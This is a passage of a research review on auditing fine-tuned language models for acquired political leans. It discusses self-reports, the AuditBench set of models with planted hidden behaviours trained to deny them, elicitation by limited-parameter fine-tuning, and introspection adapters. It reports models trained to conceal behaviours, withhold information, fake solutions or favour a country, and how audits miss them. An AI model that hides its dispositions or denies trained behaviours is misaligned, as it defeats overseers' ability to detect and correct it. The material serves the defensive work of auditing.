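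None of Blandfort and Pawar's nine evaluations measures political stance. They compare different situations for the same model, mostly an ordinary released one, whereas tracking compares the same model before and after an ideological fine-tune. General knowledge of AI worked fairly well in their evaluations because ordinary models behave alike. Slanted fine-tuning makes a model unlike the others, so general knowledge would give the wrong answer about it. Their results are therefore a reason to expect that the self-label won't move, but if it does, they don't show that the model was guessing.

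They did fine-tune some models, but on records of the models' own behaviour. The models learned to predict the kind of behaviour in the records, but the training also changed that behaviour, so a fine-tuned model partly described how it had behaved before the training. In another version, they trained models to predict features of their next reply, such as its second word. Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy at this rose from 46% to 74%, while its self-reports about its behaviour across situations hardly improved (from 0.18 to 0.19). By analogy, a model could be good at predicting its answer to a question about prison sentences and still be bad at describing its overall stance.

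### When questionnaires predict behaviour

If a stable disposition produces both the self-description and the behaviour, the two should match even when they are measured in separate conversations. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, tested this on 11 models. They gave each model a questionnaire and a task, either in one conversation or in two, and repeated this under dozens of combinations of sampling settings and system prompts to see whether the model's self-descriptions and behaviour varied together.

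One questionnaire measured the Big Five, the broad personality traits that psychologists use most often. It predicted almost nothing in either arrangement. The other asked about the task itself, with items such as "I intend to flip cards carefully" for a gambling game. Its results depended on the task:

| Behaviour | Correlation in one conversation | Correlation in separate conversations |
|---|---|---|
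| Matching confidence to accuracy | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Giving in to the user's opinion | 0.47 | −0.07 |
| Taking risks in the card game | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Associating social groups with stereotypes | −0.59 | −0.66 |

The model's report of how readily it gives in to the user matched its behaviour only while its earlier answers were in the prompt, so the questionnaire had been influencing the behaviour it was supposed to predict. An auditor who asks a model for its political label and then for its view on immigration in the same conversation runs the same risk, since the model may be staying consistent with its first answer.

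The correlations for stereotypes were negative. The more firmly a model stated that it intended to avoid stereotypes, the more it produced them, and separating the conversations made no real difference. Kocielnik and colleagues conclude that the statement and the behaviour have a common origin in training. A common cause can therefore produce a stable but inverse relation between self-description and behaviour, which an auditor who knew about the reversal could still use to predict behaviour.

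When the tasks were pooled, only Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B kept a clearly positive correlation across separate conversations. In political tests, a specific question such as "Would you defend longer prison sentences to a user who asked?" will probably predict a model's answers better than "Where do you stand politically?", but it comes close to measuring the stance a second time.

Advice is perhaps the closest thing to politics in this research, because people disagree about it and models give it in prose. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) turned questionnaire items into statements about the advice a model gives. For example, "When I am upset at someone, I try to put myself in his shoes" became a recommendation that people who are upset at someone try to put themselves in that person's shoes. They then built scenarios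 from each statement, with one option that fitted it and one that went against it. For the comparison with self-reports, they kept only scenarios on which fewer than 70% of human raters agreed, so that an obviously correct answer wouldn't override the model's own tendency.

All 25 models rated themselves in the lower half of the impulsiveness scale, yet most recommended the impulsive option more than half the time. These two measures are not quite comparable, because the midpoint of a rating scale needn't correspond to half of the scenarios. A more informative result is that the self-ratings often failed to predict which models gave more impulsive advice than others. An auditor who used self-labels to rank several models by political lean might have the same problem.

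### Self-descriptions that change on their own

The character explanation assumes that a character affects both what a model says about itself and how it answers other questions. This assumption is often wrong for characters assigned in a prompt. Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, told 12 models to be agreeable, then gave them a personality questionnaire and tested whether they changed their answer to a moral dilemma when the user disagreed.

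The researchers used logistic regression to test how well each measure predicted whether a model had been given the agreeable character. The coefficient was 3.95 for self-reported agreeableness and 0.03 for giving in to the user. A score one standard deviation higher on self-reported agreeableness went with odds about 52 times as high that the model had been given the character (e^3.95 ≈ 52). For giving in, the factor was 1.03, which is almost no difference.

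The expected link between agreeableness and giving in comes from studies of people. A chatbot could be warm and polite without changing its mind about a dilemma, so a poor choice of test may explain some of the missing effect. But Kocielnik and colleagues found a similar result with their task-specific questionnaire. Assigned characters usually made self-descriptions more consistent between conversations, but didn't make them match behaviour in any model where they hadn't matched before.

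These results concern prompts, and fine-tuning may work differently. In *The Consciousness Cluster*, Chua, Betley and colleagues trained models to claim to be conscious, and the models developed preferences that went beyond that claim, according to *When AI Says It Feels* (2026). So a model's self-label could match its stance because the self-description changed first and the other answers followed. This is most plausible when the training data is openly partisan and the speaker in it identifies as a conservative.

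### Controls for a political fine-tune

Nobody appears to have run a full set of controls on the self-label of a politically fine-tuned model. The generic-subject control is the natural place to start. The fine-tuned and original models would each rate both themselves and AI assistants in general on the same political scale. Then

self-specific shift = (change in self-rating) − (change in rating of AI assistants)

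In another invented example, again on a scale from 0 (right) to 1 (left), the model's self-rating falls by 0.20, from 0.55 to 0.35, and its rating of AI assistants falls by 0.08, from 0.60 to 0.52. The self-specific shift is therefore 0.12 to the right. The other 0.08 could come from a general change in how the model talks about AI or uses the scale.

Subtracting can also remove too much. When Blandfort and Pawar showed models the items from an exam and asked them to predict another named model's score, the predictions fitted the answering model's own results better than those of the model it was asked about (0.28 against 0.21). The models seem to have worked through the questions themselves, which affected their predictions. A right-trained model that is asked how AI assistants would answer a question about policing might likewise rely on its own answer. A rightward move in its rating of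 AI assistants would then contain some information about the model itself. Asking for an overall rating, without specific policy questions, should reduce this problem.

Two further subjects help to separate the explanations. One is a typical voter, which tests whether the model now uses the political scale differently. The other is the model as it was before fine-tuning, whose self-rating the researchers already have. For a right-trained model whose self-rating has moved right, the explanations predict roughly the following changes in its other ratings, compared with those the original model gives:

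| Subject of the question | Access to its dispositions | One internal change | A character | A guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI assistants in general | Little change | May also move right | Little change | Moves as far as the self-rating |
| A typical voter | Little change | May also move right | May move left, as a conservative might see it | Little change |
| The model before fine-tuning | Little change | May also move right | May move right, if the character was always conservative | Depends on the question |

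These predictions are only rough. If fine-tuning shifts the model's idea of the centre to the right, the model will place a typical voter further left, whether or not it is playing a character. The question about the earlier model can also reveal its own answer, because a model that has called itself right-leaning and is told that training changed its politics can infer that it used to be further left. Each question should therefore go in a new conversation.

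Loaded questions need their own control, which is easy to run. Researchers can also ask the original model "Has training moved you to the left or to the right?", even though the premise is false for that model. If it answers "right" as often as the right-trained model does, that answer is not evidence of self-knowledge.

Training matched left and right versions of a model would deal with guessing more generally. The training could follow *When AI Says It Feels*, in which researchers trained each of five small models in two opposite directions, once to express feelings and once to deny having them. Both versions of each model started from the same adapter weights, and the researchers repeated the training with five random seeds. When asked whether the end of its existence made it anxious, the version of Qwen3-4B trained to express feelings answered that it did, while the other answered that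 as an AI it had no emotions.

In a political experiment, the two versions would learn opposite answers to the same economics questions. If both then called themselves right-leaning, the label would have to come from a guess or a side effect of fine-tuning. Opposite labels would rule out both, provided the question avoided the words "left" and "right". They wouldn't distinguish between the other three explanations, which all predict opposite labels.

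Asking about topics absent from the training data is a harder test, but it is weaker when the model was trained on an ordinary free-market dataset. A model that calls itself conservative can infer that it's probably conservative on crime too, just from knowing which opinions people tend to hold together. It would be better to train models on random mixtures, such as right-leaning answers on taxation with left-leaning answers on policing, and then measure how their stance moves on topics like education and healthcare. Stereotypes won't help a model describe moves that don't follow the usual party lines. The classical-music model, which moved right on some topics and left on others, is an existing candidate for this test. If it reported the moves in both directions correctly, a guess or a simple political character would be an unlikely explanation.

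It is hardest to tell whether the model has access to its dispositions or whether a single internal change shifted both its answers and its self-description. One test is to retrain the model until its old answers on political issues return, then ask it to label itself again. If it has access to its dispositions, the label should return to about the same extent as the answers. If a shared change is responsible, whether the label returns depends on whether the retraining removes that change or only suppresses its effect on the answers. In the nearest existing result, Vaugrante and colleagues made models harmful and then retrained them, and the models' self-ratings recovered much further than their behaviour, which counts against close access.

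### Whether an auditor needs to know the source

An auditor could reasonably reply that a model's self-description can help detect drift without real introspection. If models that have moved right usually call themselves right-leaning, and models that haven't moved don't, the label is useful whatever produces it. The match could come from a single internal change that affects both the model's stance and its self-description, or from the model playing a character that describes its politics frankly.

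Blandfort and Pawar suggest asking about AI agents in general when nobody can measure a model's behaviour directly, since the answers are as accurate as self-reports and less flattering. Such guesses from general knowledge make sense for predicting where an ordinary assistant is likely to misbehave. They can't reveal that a particular model has drifted, because a model would give the same answer whether or not it had drifted.

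The source of a self-label also affects how far an auditor can trust it on a new model. Suppose a developer tests models trained on openly partisan columns and finds that their self-labels match their leanings nearly every time. If the labels came from a columnist's character that the models picked up in training, they may fail on a model that learned the same lean from academic economics. If they instead depend on a shared internal change, they could fail on a model whose training stored the lean in different layers.

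To rely on a model's self-label without knowing its source, an auditor would need to check such labels on similar models. These test models should be fine-tuned from the same original model on similar kinds of data, and they should include models with known shifts in each direction and models with no shift. The auditor would have to measure the stance of every test model, so on topics the auditor already knows how to measure, it would usually be simpler to measure the audited model directly. Self-labels would add most on topics that nobody thought to test, so the check should include topics that the auditor did not use when choosing the question's wording.

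## What a missing report means for an audit

An auditor who asks a fine-tuned model about its politics will often get no report of a political lean. The model may answer that it is balanced, that training did not change it, or that it is an AI without opinions. Fine-tuning may have left its politics unchanged, but a model that did acquire a lean could give the same answers for several different reasons, and the auditor's next step depends on which one applies.

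### Why a model with a lean may not report it

The lean may be too weak or scattered to name, as with the models trained on sports teams or classical-music tastes. An auditor can check for this by showing the model's answers to other readers, human or machine, without saying where the answers came from. If those readers can't name a lean either, the auditor should ask the model about individual issues instead.

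Even if the other readers name the lean easily, the model may be unable to tell that it has one, like the Qwen3 models that acted on new preferences long before they could report them. Such a model should rate itself just as the original model does, whatever the format of the question. It might still recognise the lean in a text. If it calls a batch of its own unsigned answers conservative, it has the concept but doesn't apply it to itself.

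A stock line such as "As an AI, I don't have personal opinions" may also have survived the fine-tuning. According to *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, ChatGPT has another version of this line, in which it describes itself as operating neutrally when the user has given it no standing instructions. That is a stronger claim, because slanted answers would make it false even if the model held no opinions.

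If the fine-tuned model's answer is a stock line, the original model should give it in nearly the same words, and both models should also give it when asked about a nonpolitical topic such as soup. The auditor can then switch to a format that doesn't allow the stock line, such as Vaugrante and colleagues' choice between French and German. If the fine-tuned model places itself further right than the original does in that format, the stock line was probably keeping it from reporting the shift.

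The last possibility is that someone trained the model to deny the lean. A developer who slants a model on purpose has an obvious motive to do this, but one who only wants a product to sound neutral might also do it without suspecting any lean. Forced formats may not help, because the denial can extend to them. The model will then look much like one that can't detect its own lean.

Comparing the fine-tuned model with the original should show whether it fails to report a shift in its stance because it can't detect the shift or because it was trained to deny it. A model that can't detect the shift will answer as the original did, whereas denial training should change the answer, perhaps from a vague disclaimer to a flat "no". The denial may also be oddly narrow, with the model freely discussing its tone and weak arithmetic but not its politics. If the auditor could get the training records,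 they would show whether the model was trained this way, since they would contain examples of the denials.

These reasons can overlap. A model that can't tell may also have a stock reply, and any answer it is forced to give will then be a guess.

### How much silence should count

How much an auditor can learn from a missing report depends on how often models with a lean report it. In an invented example, 200 of 1,000 fine-tuned models (20%) have acquired a lean. When an auditor asks, 60 of those 200 (30%) report it, and 40 of the 800 models without a lean (5%) report one anyway.

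In total, 100 models report a lean and 60 of them have one. A report therefore raises the probability of a lean from 20% to 60%. The other 900 models report nothing, and 140 of those have a lean, so silence lowers the probability only to about 16%. In general,

P(lean, given silence) = p(1 − r) ÷ [p(1 − r) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

where p is the share of models with a lean, r is the share of those that report it, and f is the share of the other models that report a lean falsely. The next table keeps p at 20% and f at 5% and varies the reporting rate, r.

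| Reporting rate | Probability of a lean after a report | Probability of a lean after silence |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 21% |
| 5% | 20% | 20% |
| 10% | 33% | 19% |
| 30% | 60% | 16% |
| 50% | 71% | 12% |
| 80% | 80% | 5% |
| 95% | 83% | 1% |

Even if half of all leaning models reported their lean, a model that reported none would still have a 12% chance of having one. Getting that chance down to 5% takes a reporting rate of 80%. If leaning models report a lean only as often as ordinary models falsely report one, the model's answer carries no information. If they report it less often than that, a missing report slightly raises the probability of a lean.

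The false-report rate mostly affects how much to trust a report. If it were 15% instead of 5%, a report would raise the probability from 20% to only 33%, while a missing report would still lower it to about 17%.

Repeating the question probably helps an auditor little, because the reasons a model doesn't report its lean mostly persist. A model that can't detect its lean the first time will probably not detect it the tenth time. If each question gave a leaning model a separate 30% chance of reporting, ten answers without a report would lower the probability that the model leans to about 1%. But if 30% means that three leaning models in ten always report and the rest never do, ten questions provide no more evidence than one. Repetition also increases the chance of a false report. If false reports are independent across questions, about 40% of models without a lean will report one at least once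 in ten attempts.

### Models with planted behaviours

Nobody appears to have measured the reporting rate for acquired political leans. The nearest figures come from Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, who built 56 models to test auditing methods. Each is a version of Llama 3.3 70B with one of 14 planted behaviours, and there are four versions for each behaviour. Many of the behaviours have nothing to do with politics, such as flattering the user or inventing citations. Three are political or moral:

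- scepticism about regulating AI, which appears when the conversation turns to specific legislation
- strong concern for animals, which leads the model to withhold information from users who might harm them
- a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests in discussions of policy

Half of the models learned their behaviour from 3,000 conversations in which an assistant shows it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. The other half learned it from 40,000 documents that describe it. Training on conversations is much closer to fine-tuning that shifts a model's political or moral stance. A model trained on slanted answers about taxation has to infer the slant, whereas a model trained on documents can repeat the descriptions it has read.

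The models often confessed when asked, until the researchers trained them not to. Sheshadri and colleagues report that before this training, models that had learned from descriptions confessed on about 51% of prompts, and those that had learned from demonstrations on about 9%. After the more effective of two kinds of denial training, those rates fell to about 2% and 1%. The prompts didn't mention the behaviour; one, for example, asked what the model would say if it could be completely transparent.

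Sheshadri and colleagues call the 9% a surprising demonstration of introspection, and it is impressive that the models sometimes named a behaviour in answer to such an open question. For an auditor, though, it is a poor reporting rate. In the invented example above, a missing report lowers the probability of a lean from 20% to 19% if the reporting rate is 9%, and to 11% if it is 51%.

These rates are shares of prompts, not of models, so the comparison is rough. The results for individual models suggest that asking repeatedly wouldn't help much, because not confessing seems to be largely a lasting property of the model. All the models trained on descriptions confessed frequently before denial training, while most of those trained on demonstrations didn't confess reliably.

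The 9% could be too low for an ordinary fine-tune. The researchers produced the demonstrations by having a Claude model act out each behaviour, with instructions to deny it if confronted. The demonstrations may therefore have taught some denial along with the behaviour, which an economics dataset would not do. However, the documents also stated that the model wouldn't admit to its behaviour, and the models trained on them still confessed about half the time. The 9% could also be too high, because the models trained on demonstrations saw thousands of examples chosen to show the behaviour clearly, while Graham and colleagues shifted GPT-4.1's politics with 200 answers about economics.

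### What an investigator found

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested how well an automated investigator could identify the planted behaviours. The investigator, an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned a model at length and then made ten guesses. A run succeeded if any of the ten was right. The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs using only ordinary chat, and in 58.0% with the best of the 12 extra tools. This tool uses a second model to write up to 100 varied openings, which the audited model continues as plain text, outside its usual role as an assistant.

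The 35.5% is not a rate of self-report, because the investigator could raise any topic and watch how the model behaved. It found flattery this way, since flattery shows up in ordinary replies. The models rarely confessed in these runs because they had all been through denial training.

Most of the best tool's advantage came from models trained on descriptions, on which it succeeded more than 80% of the time. On models trained on demonstrations and then given the more effective denial training, no tool beat plain chat by more than about two percentage points. Of the models in the set, these are the most similar to one that someone has slanted by example and then trained to hide the slant.

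The results for the political and moral behaviours vary widely. The investigator identified the concern for animals in 60 of 64 runs using chat alone. For scepticism about AI regulation, Sheshadri and colleagues give detailed figures for the version of the model that learned from descriptions and had the milder denial training. The investigator succeeded in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 15 of 16 with the best tool. Ordinary questions often failed to bring out the preference for Russia at all.

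The main difference is probably how easily each behaviour comes up. When a model withholds help for the sake of animals, the refusal is hard to miss, but scepticism about regulation doesn't show until someone mentions a bill. By analogy, an auditor should easily find a lean that affects answers on everything from policing to holidays without any self-report, but could miss one confined to a single issue even in a long conversation.

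Another of the tools, a sparse autoencoder, gave the investigator the topic it had been missing. A sparse autoencoder breaks a model's internal activations down into features that people can label. Applied to the model sceptical of AI regulation, it turned up features for AI governance and criticism of government, although the prompts were generic. The investigator then asked ordinary questions about AI policy and found the slant in 8 of 16 runs.

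AuditBench provides little evidence about false alarms, which matter just as much in the calculation above. The investigator makes ten guesses about every model, so it would make ten about a model with nothing planted in it. Trying to raise the reporting rate can also raise the false-report rate. When the researchers added a steering vector meant to make the models more honest, the models often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the investigator's success rate fell from 35.5% to 22.3%. The same could happen with introspection adapters, which are LoRA adapters that train fine-tuned models to state what they learned.

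Sheshadri and colleagues also warn that deliberately planted behaviours may be easier to find than ones that emerge more diffusely. A political shift that spreads from economics answers to other topics emerges diffusely.

### Testing how quickly a model learns

*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, published in November 2026, describes a way to test a model for a suspected behaviour without relying on its statements about itself. Kane, Jiao and colleagues reasoned that a model which already has a tendency should need less training to show it openly. The auditor fine-tunes the suspect model on blatant examples of the behaviour, but allows only a small random share of the trainable weights to change, usually between 3% and 25%. A control model gets the same training. If too few weights can change, neither model learns anything, and if all of them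 can, both learn the behaviour. In between, a model that already had the tendency shows more of the behaviour than the control.

To compare behaviours that differ in difficulty, they calculate

recovered elicitability = (behaviour score with a share p of weights trained) ÷ (behaviour score with all of them trained)

Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes claims to have run code when it has no way to run it. With 5% of the weights trained, its recovered elicitability for this behaviour was 0.64. A large search for strange behaviour had not found this model lashing out at the user or recommending hard drugs, and its recovered elicitability for both was zero. Nobody had planted the false claims about code, so the method isn't limited to artificial cases.

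The researchers also tried to extract confessions from five small models by asking leading questions and supplying the first words of a confession. Each model had a behaviour that appeared only when the prompt implied that nobody would review the reply. Control models without the behaviour produced apparent confessions at indistinguishable rates. But when the researchers trained only 5% of the weights, the models with hidden behaviours learned to show those behaviours openly more quickly than the controls did.

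Kane and colleagues then tested seven AuditBench models based on Qwen3-14B, including the ones with scepticism about AI regulation and concern for animals. All seven had learned from demonstrations and then had the more effective denial training, the combination on which the investigator's extra tools had failed with Llama. Limited-parameter fine-tuning distinguished all seven from the original Qwen model, most clearly when it trained 10–20% of the adapter's weights.

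The 200 training examples for each test didn't have to match the planted behaviour exactly. For the model sceptical of AI regulation, they were answers that dismissed safety checks inside AI companies and urged rapid release. For the one concerned about animals, they were replies that swapped meat for vegan dishes when nobody had asked.

Kane and colleagues had decided in advance to use only models in this test that showed their planted behaviour in more than half of their responses to prompts designed to trigger it, and clearly more often than the original model did. Six of the 13 candidates, including the pro-Russia model, did not meet these criteria and were left out. If such a model does not report its preference, the preference may be too weak to report, and the omission might have little to do with denial. The Llama version did show its preference more often than the original Llama,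 so the same training data can apparently produce preferences of quite different strength in different models.

These results don't justify ranking this method above AuditBench's investigator, because the investigator started with no information about what to look for, whereas Kane and colleagues chose their examples to suit each model. Kane and colleagues also don't establish how often the method misses a behaviour or raises a false alarm, so its results can't be used in a calculation like the one above. The method doesn't show when a behaviour appears, so an auditor might learn that a model leans against AI regulation without learning which conversations bring that out.

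A political version would be easy to design. The auditor would fine-tune the suspect model and its predecessor on openly right-leaning answers, and fresh copies of both on openly left-leaning ones. If the suspect model has a hidden right-wing lean, it should learn the right-leaning answers faster than its predecessor does, but not the left-leaning ones. If it learns both faster, it might only have become more willing to voice opinions. The method seems most useful for a lean that appears only in situations the auditor hasn't thought to test, since one that appears in ordinary answers can be found more directly.

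### Checks to run beside asking

An auditor should mainly test the model's stance before and after fine-tuning, and include questions on topics absent from the training data. Training on economics shifted GPT-4.1's stance most on criminal justice, so a test limited to economics would have missed the largest shift. The auditor also needs a comparison model trained on neutral or oppositely slanted data, since even training on mathematics problems can change a model's Political Compass score.

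A missing report adds little to such a test, as the invented example shows. Suppose the stance test detects 90% of leans and wrongly flags 10% of models without one. If the test finds no lean, the probability of a lean falls from 20% to 2.7%. If the model also doesn't report a lean when asked, the probability falls to 2.0%, assuming the two checks fail independently. In practice, both checks may well miss a weak lean.

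Asking a model about its stance is better used to find leads. It takes little effort, and a report that triples the probability that the model leans one way justifies a closer look, particularly if the model names an issue that the test left out. Asking also doesn't require the earlier model, as a before-and-after test does. The company that did the fine-tuning will usually have that model, but an outside auditor may not.

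Inspecting the training data can show where a lean came from and suggest topics to test. Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* describes a blind exercise in which four teams investigated a model with a hidden objective, using methods that included analysis of its training data. Three of the four teams found the objective, according to Sheshadri and colleagues.

An acquired lean is harder to find this way, because it is never stated in the training data, which may also pass moderation. Scoring the training answers for slant would probably catch the free-market economics set, but it would be less likely to catch the balanced set, which took no side and still moved GPT-4.1 to the right. Small amounts of such data are also harder to detect. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) planted examples that made models favour one politician.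 Monitoring the data could find these examples, but with less precision as they became rarer.

US federal rules on political neutrality in AI rely on developers' documents and on tests, not on what models say about themselves. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), a memo from the White House budget office (OMB), requires agencies buying a language model to request at least its usage policy, a summary of the model or its data, user guides and a channel for complaints. Agencies may also request the results of the vendor's own bias tests, such as paired prompts on political topics. The General Services Administration, which handles much federal purchasing, went further in a contract clause that took effect in October 2026. The clause lets the government run automated tests for bias and unsolicited ideological content, as Will (2026) reports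 in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. Contractors must also disclose, within seven days, any change that materially increases bias in a model's output. A contractor that fine-tunes its model could hardly know of such a change without testing the model before and after.

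## Training models to report what fine-tuning changed

If fine-tuned models rarely mention what they have learned, researchers can try training them to do so. Plunkett and colleagues' work on decision weights suggests that this can help, because training models on correct reports for half the characters improved their reports for the other half. More recently, researchers have trained a single add-on across hundreds or thousands of fine-tuned models, then attached it to a new model and asked that model what had changed. Nobody appears to have built such an add-on for acquired political leanings, so the evidence comes from other kinds of change.

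### Putting a weight change into words

An auditor may have a fine-tuned model but not its training data, or may have too much data to read. The changes in the weights contain information about what the model learned, but they consist of millions of numbers. Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, trained a LoRA adapter that makes a fine-tuned model describe these changes in words.

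Call the original model M, the weight change from the i-th fine-tuning Δᵢ, and the new adapter A. For each fine-tuned model, the researchers have a question x, such as "What topic have you been trained on?", and the correct answer y. Training adjusts A to minimise

L(A) = −average of log p(y | x, M + Δᵢ + A)

Here p is the probability that the original model, with both additions, gives to the correct answer, and the average is over all the fine-tuned models. A fine-tuned model adds 0.69 to the sum if p is 0.5 and 4.6 if p is 0.01. M and Δᵢ stay frozen. Every fine-tuned model gets the same adapter and the same question, so the adapter can only do well by making the answer depend on Δᵢ.

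In the first test, each of 4,760 models had learned to act as a fan of a different topic, but only when a message began with a certain code. Goel and colleagues trained the adapter on 4,660 of these models and tested it on the other 100. A judge scored how closely the topic each model named matched the real one, on a scale from 1 to 5. For Qwen3-4B, the average score was 1.21 without the adapter and 4.76 with it.

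The 100 test topics include "Social Democracy" and "Class Warfare", but the test didn't involve political stance. The training answers came from a model instructed to be a big fan of the topic and to mention it in every answer. If the adapter answers "Social Democracy", it has named a subject the model tends to bring up, but nobody measured whether the model's political stance had moved left.

The second test is closer to an acquired lean. Each model learned from 100 short news stories that all expanded on one headline, such as one about a dragon boat race in Vancouver. The headline itself never appeared in the stories, and the adapter had to make the model state it. This also worked well, but neither adapter could do the other's job:

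| Qwen3-4B with | Score on hidden topics | Score on news headlines |
|---|---|---|
| Adapter trained on topics | 4.76 | 1.25 |
| Adapter trained on headlines | 1.22 | 4.22 |
| No adapter | 1.21 | 1.00 |

An adapter trained only on models fine-tuned to be fans of particular topics would therefore probably be useless for reporting political leans. Goel and colleagues blame the small, uniform training set.

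### Introspection adapters

In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) kept the same loss but used larger models and much more varied training. They first fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B into 682 models with known behaviours, in eight categories, none of which is about politics. One model mentions tidal pools in any context, another introduces errors only when asked to fix spelling, and a third always picks the cheapest home. Others downplay fire risks or give safety-minded medical advice.

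They then trained a single adapter across these models, usually leaving out one or two of the categories. The questions were general, such as whether the model had any unusual characteristics, and the correct answers described the behaviour in the first person.

An adapter trained this way often invents behaviours. To reduce this, Shenoy and colleagues held back a tenth of the behaviours and had the adapter describe models with those behaviours. A judge scored each description from 1 to 10 for accuracy. They paired descriptions that scored at least 7 with ones that scored at least two points lower, and also paired true descriptions with descriptions of unrelated behaviours. They then used direct preference optimisation to train the adapter to favour the better description in each pair. This second stage increased the share of correct reports, especially on AuditBench, the previous section's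 set of 56 models with planted behaviours.

Adapters worked much better on larger Qwen3 models. Without an adapter, models of every size described their behaviour correctly in under 10% of answers. An adapter raised the rate to 37.7% for the model with 0.6 billion parameters and 77.3% for the one with 14 billion, even without the second stage.

Those rates are for new behaviours from categories the adapter was trained on. On AuditBench, whose behaviours are of other kinds, adapters for the 14-billion-parameter model did much worse. Their rate rose from 1.9% with one training category to 10.0% with five, then levelled off. A political lean would also be a new kind of behaviour for these adapters, so 10% is a better guide than 77% to how well a model of this size would report one.

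The Llama adapter did better. AuditBench's automated investigator identified the planted behaviour in 59% of runs when it could use the adapter, compared with 53% for the next-best tool. Sheshadri and colleagues reported 58.0% for their best tool, so the adapter's lead may be smaller than six percentage points. With the adapter attached, 50 of the 56 models described their behaviour correctly at least once, although all of them had been trained not to confess. An adapter might therefore overcome a model's trained denials, and perhaps also a stock statement that it has no opinions.

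### Whether the adapter adds the knowledge

A model that gives a correct report with an adapter might not be able to do so without it, because the adapter might have learned to infer the behaviour from the weight change, as an outside investigator would. Shenoy and colleagues think the adapter mostly brings out information the model already has, but they don't claim that this is introspection in a strict sense.

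The best evidence that these reports draw on information in the fine-tuned models is that very small additions also work. In Qwen3-14B, adding one fixed vector at a single layer multiplied the rate of correct reports by about 2.4. The same vector goes into every fine-tuned model, so it can't contain information about a particular one. If two models then give different, correct reports, the difference must come from the models.

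The researchers also examined the internals of a model trained to attach a caution label to every sentence. When the model answered a question about itself, words related to this habit became likely in the middle layers. Without an adapter, they faded before the final layers, but with one they remained likely through to the output. If a political lean works the same way, a model could contain usable information about its politics and still describe itself to an auditor as neutral.

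There is also some evidence that models trained on explanations can do more than imitate them. In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues trained models to explain the predictions of similar models. The trained models' explanations often fitted their own current behaviour better than the behaviour of the models they were meant to explain. This happened only when the training explanations stayed close enough to the trained models' own behaviour.

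Adapters are worse at getting a model to report behaviours it had before the adapter's training began. Shenoy and colleagues tested this with two AuditBench behaviours: giving Anthropic researchers only positive feedback and faking solutions to impossible programming problems. Models reported these behaviours in 22% and 26% of answers when fine-tuning added them afterwards, but in 8% and 10% when the model used to train the adapter already had them.

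This difference is partly helpful for detecting an acquired lean. GPT-4.1 leaned slightly left on economics before Graham and colleagues fine-tuned it, and an auditor looking for drift wants a report of only what changed after that. But a company that fine-tunes a model in several rounds would have to train its adapter on the model from before the first round. Otherwise, the adapter might treat an early shift as part of the model's starting point.

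### The political and moral cases

AuditBench's three political or moral behaviours concern AI regulation, animals and Russia. There are four versions of each, making 12 models. With the adapter, only six models in the whole set never gave a correct description, so at least six of these 12 gave at least one. The adapter also can't have failed on every version of two of the behaviours, since that would mean eight models never gave a correct description.

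"At least once" is a low bar, though, and the grading was lenient. In an example from the grader's instructions, the model actually withholds information from users who might harm animals, but a report that it will mention animal welfare on every possible subject counts as correct. When Kane and colleagues scored the behaviour itself from 0 to 100, withholding help on animal grounds scored 100, while completing the task with unrequested comments about animal ethics scored 50.

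Another of the grader's examples is more worrying for politics, because it accepts a report that omits the direction of the change. If a model tends to give very long answers, the report "I have issues with response length" counts as correct, though it leaves out whether the answers are too long or too short. By that standard, a model that had moved right on taxation could pass by reporting that it had unusual views on tax. Kane and colleagues do score the regulation behaviour by direction, giving 100 to a clearly anti-regulation conclusion and 0 to a balanced or favourable one. Reports of a political lean would also need to be graded by direction.

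According to the documentation for *dynamic loracle qwen3 14b*, a related tool that reads adapter weights, loose paraphrases of the AuditBench behaviours inflate the tool's scores by a factor of about 1.3 to 2.5.

### False reports

Shenoy and colleagues report that introspection adapters have a high false-positive rate. An adapter tends to report one of the behaviours from its training even when the model it is attached to has none of them, especially when that model is the original one. One test looked at claims of underperforming on purpose, which was among the behaviours in the adapter's training. AuditBench models that don't do this claimed it in 15.8% of answers.

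If answers were independent, a model with that rate would make the false claim at least once in ten answers 82% of the time. The result for 50 of the 56 models is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how often unaffected models produce the same descriptions. An auditor should compare the suspect model's rate with that of similar models without the behaviour. Shenoy and colleagues had no harmless fine-tuned versions of Llama 70B as controls.

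An adapter's reports also depend on the mix of models it was trained on. When the training set included the 100 models with benign roles, correct reports of AuditBench's misaligned behaviours fell from 40.5% to 25.6% on average. The researchers suspect that training on so many harmless models made the adapter less likely to report harm. Similarly, an adapter trained mostly on partisan models might report a political lean in every model, and one trained mostly on models with odd habits might never report a view on taxation.

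Adapters can also memorise their training models. Boëlle, Dixon and Ramé (2026), in *WaXup*, found that an adapter's training loss dropped below 0.01 within 300 steps, after which its performance on AuditBench got slightly worse. Their remedy is to create extra training models by averaging the weights of two existing ones:

mixed model = λ × (model 1) + (1 − λ) × (model 2)

where λ is a random number between 0 and 1. The adapter learns to describe both behaviours of the mixed model. When three-quarters of the training examples were mixtures, correct reports on AuditBench rose by 4.7 percentage points. Mixing also helped with models whose fine-tuning used a different adapter rank, learning rate or number of passes over the data. This matters for audits because an outside company is unlikely to fine-tune with the same settings as the researchers.

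*LoRAcles* instead uses a separate language model that takes the adapter weights as input and answers questions about them. This model also does very well on AuditBench, but it hallucinates and picks up only the most salient changes. That could be a serious weakness in detecting an acquired lean. The most salient change in a model trained on 200 free-market economics answers may be that it writes like an economist. A report of that change would be true but would omit the model's shift on criminal justice.

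### Side effects nobody chose

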